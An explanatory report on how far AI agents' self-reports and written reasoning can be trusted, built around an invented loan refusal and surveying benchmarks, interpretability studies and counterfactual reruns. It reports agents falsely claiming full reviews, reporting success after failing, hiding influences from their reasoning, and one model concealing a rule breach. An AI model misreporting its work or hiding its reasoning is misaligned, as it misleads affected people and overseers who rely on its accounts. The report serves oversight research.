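| Model | Runs with unread files | Falsely claimed a full review* | Didn't disclose the gap* | Misleading in total* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
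| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
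| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

*As a share of that model's runs with unread files.

Grok-4.6's reports rarely contained false claims but usually omitted that the work was incomplete, so a check for false statements alone would rate it far too highly. More capable Claude and GPT models were no more likely to disclose incomplete work than smaller models in the same family.

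The false claims also hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58% of them, compared with 32% in runs where it read every file. The miss rate was highest, at 77%, when the agent said its review was incomplete, but those reports at least warned readers that files had been left out.

Agents could also read something and then misdescribe it. In some runs of the proofs job, the agent restated a faulty step in its correct, textbook form, approved the proof, and said it had checked every line. A lending agent might similarly describe an unusual employment contract, such as one that renews automatically, as an ordinary fixed-term contract.

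#### The effect of subagents

In a separate experiment with six of the models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use subagents or prohibited it. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files read from 87% to 97% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading when subagents were required, compared with 80.7% when they were prohibited. As a share of all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews had gaps to hide.

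One possible reason is that the main agent repeats what its subagents report. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a lender's subagent returned "credit file checked" after reading only the first page, the applicant might receive that claim in a letter.

#### From file reviews to decisions about people

The 80.4% figure shouldn't be applied to loan refusals. The loan agent had three documents to read, not hundreds, and Smyth and colleagues say simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five jobs and designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between models.

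The results are more relevant where the file on a person is long, as with a disability claim supported by years of medical letters. "We considered all the evidence you sent" is a standard sentence in such decisions, and it is the kind of claim that agents got wrong. A controller that logs tool calls can easily check it by listing the documents the agent never opened, without asking the agent.

### Success reported after failure

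The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their jobs. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, studied tasks that agents could not finish as instructed because, for example, a file was missing or a source was unavailable. Some agents guessed or used a substitute and then reported success. Xu and colleagues call this completion unfaithfulness and define it by two yes-or-no judgements. Let $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ be 1 if the trace supports that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if not. Let $\phi_{\text{report}}$ be 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if not. The report is unfaithful when

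$$\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}$$

This is a failure of record fidelity, as this report uses the term. An agent passes the test if it admits that it failed or discloses that it used a substitute. The lending agent would fail if it said "I checked your credit file" when the credit database had been down and it had assumed a clean record.

With neutral instructions, the small open model Qwen3-8B gave unfaithful reports in 74% of test runs and Gemma3-12B in 58%. Telling the agents to report failures and limitations reduced these figures to 33% and 38%. A lender could easily add that instruction, but it evidently isn't enough to make the reports reliably faithful.

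Xu and colleagues also tried to detect unfaithful runs from the models' internal states. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the states from the first step of a run, the last few steps and the final report. They scored the probe by the chance that it gives a random unfaithful run a higher risk score than a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on three models, while the best judge model scored at most 0.84, even with access to the whole trace. The probe's risk scores were already higher for unfaithful runs partway through, before the agent had written its report.

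This allows early intervention. When the probe's score passed a threshold, the software prompted the agent to check whether the evidence supported its claims. With neutral instructions, that cut unfaithful reports to 16% for Qwen3-8B and 19% for Gemma3-12B. But reading a model's internal states requires running it on your own machines, so a lender that rents a model can't use the method unless the provider offers it. Xu and colleagues tested only small models, and the probe may be detecting signs of a failed task rather than any awareness that the report is false.

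Larger models invent actions too. Smyth and colleagues cite an April 2025 investigation by the research lab Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI blamed the false claims on graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

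OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the more direct approach of training a model to report afterwards when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on this work, gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of whether it makes things up. The model made something up and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and did so without confessing in only 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to making something up when it hadn't. It therefore confessed to 93% of its inventions, but more than a fifth of its confessions were false. A lender that forwarded them unchecked would sometimes apologise for mistakes that hadn't happened. Models also don't confess to errors they haven't detected, so an agent that had misread the settled debt as unpaid wouldn't report the mistake.

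### How a model explained its addition

There is usually no log against which to check an agent's report of its reasons. In one small case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead traced part of the computation, using the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95.

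When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer to a sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method works and the answer was right, but tracing the model's computation showed that it had used a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training directly shaped how it adds, without anybody writing the method down.

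The same could easily happen with loans. Training text contains many explanations of loan refusals that cite low income, bad debts and insecure jobs. A model can give our applicant such an explanation regardless of how it weighed her file, and "your contract ends too soon" will sound right because lenders do refuse people for that.

A model can also report a reasoning step that apparently never took place. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the tracing showed no evidence of any calculation. An agent that tells a loan applicant "I weighed your income against the repayments" could be making the same kind of claim.

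These are selected examples from one older model. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. The examples show that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often this happens. People make such mistakes too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from the 1970s by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

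### Some access to internal states

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report on their own internal states, an ability called introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025), researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. They got the pattern for "all caps", for example, by recording the model's states on text in capitals and subtracting its states on a comparison text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the models never reported one.

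In another experiment from the same work, the experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when the experimenter also planted the concept of bread in the model's states from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its reports on what it meant therefore seem to depend on its earlier states, not just the text. This is the best reason to ask an agent for its account during the run rather than weeks later, although a success rate of 20% under favourable conditions is a poor basis for a legal explanation. According to the work, the model may have made up everything in its replies apart from noticing and naming the concept.

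Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models can even detect an injected concept. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its internal states alone. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. (Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the original test on the Claude models, because outsiders don't have access to their internals.) In another type of experiment, a simple classifier could match the models' apparent knowledge of their own states using only the input. Likewise, a lending agent that correctly names the short contract may have no special access to its own states, since anyone who read the file might guess the same.

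### Training models to explain their decisions

The experiment closest to a lending decision avoids that problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between apartments that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight $w_i$ for each attribute $x_i$ and picked the option with the higher total:

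$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

The training data contained the choices but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights each model used from its new choices, and separately asked the model to state them. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Before this training, the correlations were about 0.10 and zero, so common-sense guesses about the weights don't explain the result.

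A correlation of 0.5 means that the stated weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the actual ones. Training on examples of correct self-reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, which accounts for more than half of the variation. The training also improved reports of preferences that the models already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. They don't claim that the models introspect, since a model that learns a preference may simply learn to describe it correctly at the same time.

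An agent can learn to make good decisions well before it learns to explain them accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran a similar experiment on open models and measured both abilities during training. At an early point, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its self-reports matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Some smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to explain their choices. A lender that tested only its agent's decisions would not find out whether the agent could explain them accurately.

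Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to distinguish models with accurate self-reports from the others without reading the reports. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting relied on more of the same internal parts (an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others). If this held for real agents, a provider could test whether a model's explanations have any connection to its decisions. So far the method has worked only for simple, artificial preferences.

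Other research on trained self-explanation is encouraging but has a similar limit. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations followed changes in its own behaviour better than they matched the fixed answers it was trained on, which would help when a provider updates a model. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, helped the skill carry over to new tasks. But ordinary models have had no such training for lending. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that self-reports can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Our applicant might get one reason if the lender asks why the agent refused, and another if it asks whether the phone debt mattered.

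This kind of training also needs correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues had them because they had chosen the weights themselves, but nobody chose the weights that a lending agent gives to a short contract or an old debt. The lender would first have to measure those weights by changing facts in applications and seeing how the decisions change. Asking the agent what would have changed its decision only produces another self-report.

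## Whether the agent's written reasoning reflects what decided the case

The lender doesn't have to rely on a self-report, because the trace contains reasoning the agent wrote before it refused the loan. Step 6 reads: "Repayments affordable on current pay. Contract ends in five months. Income not secure for the loan term." If the agent actually refused because of the settled phone debt, even a perfect summary of this text would mislead the applicant.

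### Hint tests

Researchers usually look for gaps between written reasoning and computation with a hint test:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue.

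A switch without a mention counts as unfaithful, because the reasoning left out something that changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models built to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%.

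Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A lender that keeps only the reasons an agent gives with its decision may therefore keep the less informative text.

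Anthropic has stopped relying on hint tests for its newer models. It wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, that recent models no longer follow hints often enough for the results to mean much. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that used an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. But many of the newest models return only a provider's summary of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included some mentions that the summaries left out.

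The percentages also depend on how the reasoning is judged. In the same replication, Claude Opus 4.8 judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to be much more faithful than Claude 3 Opus did from the same transcripts. Claude 3 Opus's figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

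All thirty models acknowledged a hint less often in their reasoning when the hint was correct. The median gap was 34 points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A model that can make an ordinary argument for the right answer may not need to mention the hint. The phone debt is similar, because the short contract already gives the agent an acceptable reason to refuse.

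Other tests compare the reasoning with what the model does next. Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. In one narrow test of misbehaviour, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of the cases in which it continued to compromise a piece of research, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Even a perfect match wouldn't answer the applicant's question, because an agent that writes "income not secure" and then refuses the application has acted consistently with its reasoning, whatever led it to write that.

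### Facts that arrive in documents

A hint in a question reaches a model directly, but an agent has to fetch a credit file with a tool and interpret the debts in it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this difference on 15 open models. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives material that shows which side the user favours. They varied whether this material came in the user's message or from a tool, and whether it was a plain summary of the user's views or raw documents, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

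Gema and colleagues then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the material. They counted only cases where the same model took no firm position when it was not given the material.

For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision most often when the user's message contained a plain summary, and least often when a tool returned raw documents. Difficulty reading the documents doesn't seem to explain this, since the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the user's side correctly more than 80% of the time.

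Let $f$ be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $v$ the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. The share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference silently is

$$u = f(1 - v)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records it for 60% of those answers, $u$ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. On every model, $u$ was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 0.03 to 0.21.

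The lending agent received the payslip, contract and credit file from tools. So the omission of the phone debt from step 6 is only weak evidence that the debt didn't matter. The comparison is imperfect because a model may have learned not to admit to flattering a user's politics, whereas a lender expects its agent to discuss debts.

The lender could tell its agent to name the source of every relevant fact and explain how it affected the decision. When Gema and colleagues tried a similar instruction, the gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent adoption of user messages became more common, so the reasoning had got worse.

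### Faithfulness as information flow

Hint tests find only the influences that researchers thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that works for any task. They divide a run into a prompt $P$, reasoning $C$ and an answer $A$. If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the prompt that bears on the answer reaches it through the reasoning. If it is unfaithful, some of that information takes a shortcut from $P$ to $A$. They set three conditions:

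- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer. Formally, $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer, is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer. Formally, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning would change the answer.

(Sufficiency here concerns the reasoning text. The test of the same name that Shanklin and colleagues examined concerns the facts that an explanation names.)

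Completeness is the condition relevant to the phone debt. If the agent's reasoning is complete, someone who reads it for many applicants and guesses each decision wouldn't guess any better by also seeing the applicants' files.

Suppose that for one group of applicants the reasoning says only "Repayments affordable on current pay. Contract ends in five months." Half of them have an old debt on file. The agent refuses 95% of the applicants with a debt and 55% of those without. From the reasoning alone, the guesser can only put the chance of refusal at 75% for everybody. The files would help, and the amount by which they help is

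$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(0.75) - \frac{H(0.95) + H(0.55)}{2} \approx 0.81 - 0.64 = 0.17 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty about an event with probability $p$. The debt affects decisions without appearing in the reasoning, and the measure detects it.

Our applicant's step 6 has one more sentence, "Income not secure for the loan term". If the agent refuses almost everyone about whom it writes this, the files don't improve the guess, and the reasoning counts as complete. Yet the debt may have made the agent more likely to write that sentence. The debt would then have influenced the decision through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. A good score for completeness therefore wouldn't establish that the letter includes the deciding factor.

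To estimate these quantities, Jia and colleagues hide the prompt or the reasoning from the model and see how its answer changes, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each. They tested the measures on two models. When the models followed a hint, one acknowledged it in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The measures of uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models correctly, but a measure based on hiding the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order. Hiding the prompt gave unreliable results when a model was nearly certain of its answer, as it may often be in routine refusals.

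Training can lead a model to leave out of its written reasoning what decided its answer. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, taught the model to follow the hint but seldom to mention it. When they changed the training so that the model learned mainly through its reasoning text, it mentioned the hint much more often. A lender that rents a finished model can't control how it was trained.

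### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model may settle on its answer early and then go on writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They took reasoning by two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict the final answer from successive points in the text. They did this in three ways:

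- a probe, trained on the model's internal states, predicted the answer
- the model itself had to answer immediately
- another model read the reasoning so far and said which answer, if any, it had reached

On questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader was. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means that the text kept pace with the internal states. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning was performative even on hard questions.

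Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine smaller open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated whether the model had internally settled on the answer and whether the text had stated it. On average, the two agreed in only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model had already settled but the text still read like deliberation. When the researchers replaced passages of this text with other text, the models' accuracy hardly changed.

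The lending agent could have settled on a refusal while reading the credit file. If so, step 6 came too late to affect the decision. It might still be true, just as an experienced loan officer may see at a glance that an application will fail and then write down the right reason. But the order of the text would no longer support step 6, because the decision would not have followed from the reasons as it appears to.

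### The steps that look important and the steps that matter

When part of the reasoning does shape the answer, readers struggle to tell which part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning. A step's importance is the change it makes to the probability that the model reaches its original answer:

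$$\text{importance} = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about a possible mistake. The first changed nothing, while the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Suppose the lending agent refuses the loan in 60% of restarts from just after "Contract ends in five months" and in 98% from just after "Income not secure for the loan term". The second sentence would have an importance of 0.38. If the agent already refused in 97% of restarts from before step 6, no sentence in that step could add more than 0.03, and the cause would be something the agent had read.

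Du and colleagues asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone. On one set of problems, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the reasoning led to a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right. The study tested language models reading small models' work on maths problems, so the figures may differ for people reading loan files. They are still discouraging for software that has to pick the decisive steps out of a trace.

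A hint also reduced the influence of the reasoning. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about everyday disputes and asked it whether the author was in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one step that mattered to the answer fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one. In the other hinted responses, the answer was nearly fixed before the model began to write, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint had little effect on it. A single damaging entry in a credit file might make a refusal nearly certain in the same way.

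This measure of importance can also understate a step's role. A step that the argument logically requires scores zero if the model would reach the same conclusion from any starting point.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in a single case

An access request concerns one decision, so a model's average rate of unfaithful reasoning is of limited use to the applicant. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eleven methods identify individual cases of unfaithful reasoning. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models. They marked a piece as unfaithful if, for example, it skipped steps or seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance.

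Having a language model judge the whole text worked best overall. Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfaithful cases the method catches. If half the alarms are false and the method misses half the unfaithful cases, the score is 50.

| Subject | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
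| Logic | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Factual questions | 69.7 | 76.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Maths | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |

The scores are generally lower for the two stronger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing explanations, which makes the unfaithful ones harder to spot. All four models are now old, and lenders are likely to use more capable ones.

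A more serious limitation of the labels is that the experts could see only the text, so they could recognise reasoning that looked unfaithful but not reasoning that omitted a cause. Step 6 is short, coherent and consistent with the refusal, so they would probably have labelled it faithful even if the phone debt had decided the case.

Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the influence themselves. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read each transcript and score how far the model had tailored its answer to the user. Pooled across eight models, a tailored answer had a 0.71 to 0.73 chance of scoring higher than an untailored one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the preference came from a tool, GPT-5.6-Luna did no measurably better with the written reasoning than with only the rest of the transcript. It also did worse in the conditions where silent adoption was more common.

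A lender could use a detector like this to choose which cases to investigate first, but a low score wouldn't be enough to assure the applicant that step 6 gives the true reason.

### When written reasoning is more reliable

Written reasoning deserves more trust when a model can't do the task without it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why such tasks exist. A model performs a limited number of computing steps for each fragment of text it produces. Some problems need more steps than that, and each step may depend on the result of the one before. A model can solve these problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which makes the text part of the computation.

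The results on hard science questions fit this explanation, and Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it. But in tests by Li and colleagues, written reasoning improved accuracy most on the kinds of problem where its timing was least faithful. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems. It also concerned when the model settled on an answer, and reasoning written after that point can still give the right grounds.

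An agent probably doesn't need written reasoning to make many routine eligibility decisions. In the loan case, it has three short documents and a lending policy. Repaying €6,000 over 36 months costs about €167 a month before interest, which is small compared with an income of €2,900, and the contract ends before the loan does. A capable model could probably decide this at once. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen thousands of similar problems can solve even one designed to require reasoning by recognising familiar patterns, and refusing a loan because of a short contract is not unusual. The case therefore looks more like the recall questions, where performative reasoning was common, although this is an inference and not a measurement on lending agents.

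If a self-employed applicant had two years of irregular invoices, the agent would have to add them up, allow for missing months and compare the result with the loan repayments. If it did this in writing, the totals in its reasoning would probably be the ones it used. But its final judgement that the income was too unstable could still depend on something it didn't mention.

Incomplete reasoning can also be informative. Step 6 shows that the agent got the contract's end date right and thought the repayments were affordable. If it had mistaken the settled debt for an unpaid one and relied on that, the mistake might well have appeared there. In a study by Gema and colleagues, the written reasoning helped an older, weaker model, GPT-4o mini, look for tailored answers in all four conditions. The lender can reasonably treat step 6 as evidence about the decision, as long as the letter presents it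 as the agent's own notes.

### Translating internal activations into text

Some researchers try to read the model's internal states, called activations, instead of its written reasoning. One method, the logit lens, takes the activations partway through the computation and shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Another, Patchscopes, inserts the activations into a separate prompt that leads a model to describe their content.

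Li and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate when a model had settled on an answer, and the results matched those from Patchscopes on about 75% of steps. They also removed the part of the activations that corresponded to the answer. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model on planning problems, where the removal changed the correctness of the answer in 55% of trials. The removed activations therefore helped determine the answer, at least in that case.

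Anthropic has a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, recounts an example from that model's system card. The model used macros against instructions and added a meaningless line of code indicating that it hadn't. The tool described this as a "trick to obscure intent", but the model's written reasoning contained nothing like that.

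If a tool like this produced a translation that mentioned "old debt, settled", it would show only that the agent's activations contained information about the phone debt. They almost certainly would, whether or not the debt affected the decision, because the agent read the credit file. To show that the debt mattered, somebody would have to remove that information and see whether the refusal changed.

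The translation could also be wrong. Software that turns activations into fluent sentences can add plausible details, just as a summariser can, and there is no correct text to compare the result with. Li and colleagues could check their readings because each problem had a known right answer, but a loan application has none. One striking example from a system card doesn't show how often the tool misses or invents things. As with the probe for false reports of success, a lender that rents its model usually can't use these methods.

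For now, a translation would be more useful as a lead than as a reason to put in a letter. If it mentioned the phone debt, the lender would know to test whether that debt affected the decision.

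## Rerunning the agent with changed facts

The lender can test whether the phone debt mattered by removing it from the applicant's file and running the agent again. This test, called a counterfactual rerun, compares only facts and decisions, so it works even if the provider hides the model's reasoning and nobody can see the model's internal states.

### Counterfactual explanations

Before there were AI agents, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain an automated decision by naming a change in the person's data that would have changed the result, with everything else the same. In the paper's example, an applicant learns that the lender refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, because telling applicants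 they would have got the loan with a far higher income doesn't show them how much they needed.

An explanation like this describes how a decision depends on facts outside the system rather than the logic inside it. Wachter and colleagues saw this as its main practical advantage, because a model can contain millions of interacting values that nobody could explain to a borrower. The borrower can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. The European Court of Justice later suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation.

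With an AI agent, the test also doesn't rely on the agent's own account. If the agent usually refuses with the debt on file and usually approves without it, the debt matters, whatever is written in step 6 of the trace. The test doesn't show why it matters. The agent might have misread the debt as unpaid, or it might treat any past debt harshly. The lender could check by rerunning the agent with "paid in full" displayed more prominently in the credit file. A sharp fall in refusals would suggest a misreading.

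### The procedure for an agent

A lender that wants to test one fact can proceed as follows:

1. Restore the model version, instructions and tool results from the original run.
2. Run the agent again on the original facts, to get a baseline.
3. Change one fact everywhere it appears, and nothing else.
4. Run both versions many times, because the agent's decisions can vary on identical inputs.
5. Compare the refusal rates.

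The first step depends on the trace. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that an auditor who replays a decision and gets a different answer can't tell whether chance, a new model version or a changed input is responsible unless the trace covers all three. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* can replace a live tool with one that returns a fixed result for each query. It can also run the versions being compared in random order, so that if the provider updates the model partway through, one version isn't affected more than the other.

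To give our applicant a permanent contract, the lender has to edit the contract itself, any mention of it in the application, and any payslip that describes her as temporary. If a subagent had reported "elevated risk" after reading the old contract, the lender would have to rerun that subagent too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a language model to write pairs of loan applications that differed in a single concept, and instructed it to keep everything else the same and the wording natural. If the lender removes the debt, the edited credit file should look like what the database normally returns for someone with no entries, without a gap where the debt was.

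The lender also has to count failed runs separately. In the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the software entered a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the agent's output, and the records didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. If a lender's software recorded every crashed run as a refusal, the comparison would be misleading.

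The effect of a fact is the difference between the two refusal rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{original facts}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{changed fact})$$

An effect of 1 means the change turns certain refusal into certain approval. An effect of 0 means the change makes no difference, and a negative effect means it makes refusal more likely.

### The results for the refused applicant

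The invented lender runs three versions of the application, 20 times each:

| Version | Refusals | Refusal rate | Effect | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Settled phone debt deleted | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | ±0.20 |
| Permanent contract | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | ±0.18 |

The margins allow for the luck of the draw in a small number of runs. For refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ runs, the margin is

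$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the debt, this gives $1.96\sqrt{0.0475/20+0.16/20}\approx 0.20$, so the effect plausibly lies between 0.55 and 0.95. For the contract, the range is −0.08 to 0.28, which includes zero.

The debt is therefore the deciding factor. The effect of the contract can't be told from zero, which is not the same as showing that it is zero. If the rates stayed the same, the lender would need about 70 runs of each version to detect an effect of 0.10. (The formula is rough when a rate is close to 1, but more careful methods lead to the same two conclusions here.)

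A letter based on the agent's written reasoning would cite the applicant's contract as a reason for the refusal, but the agent would still refuse the applicant about 85% of the time if the contract were permanent. The lender can check a draft letter against these results before sending it.

The applicant may be unable to change the true reason for the decision. Wachter and colleagues recognised that a counterfactual may rest on correct data that the person can't alter, and they recommended offering several different counterfactuals. The applicant can't undo a debt from 2021, but she can contest the decision by arguing that €180, long since paid, shouldn't outweigh everything else. The lender could also test changes within her control, such as a smaller loan.

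### Why a single rerun is not enough

When the contract was changed to permanent, the agent approved 3 of the 20 applications. A lender that tried this change only once would have had a 15% chance of seeing an approval and wrongly naming the contract as the reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about faithfulness tests in general, many of which treat a single run's output as definitive.

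Lenders can't simply switch the variation off. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), hosted models vary even at a temperature of 0 because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. A model that a lender runs on its own machine, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, can repeat itself exactly. For the hosted models in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), users could set the temperature only if they turned reasoning off.

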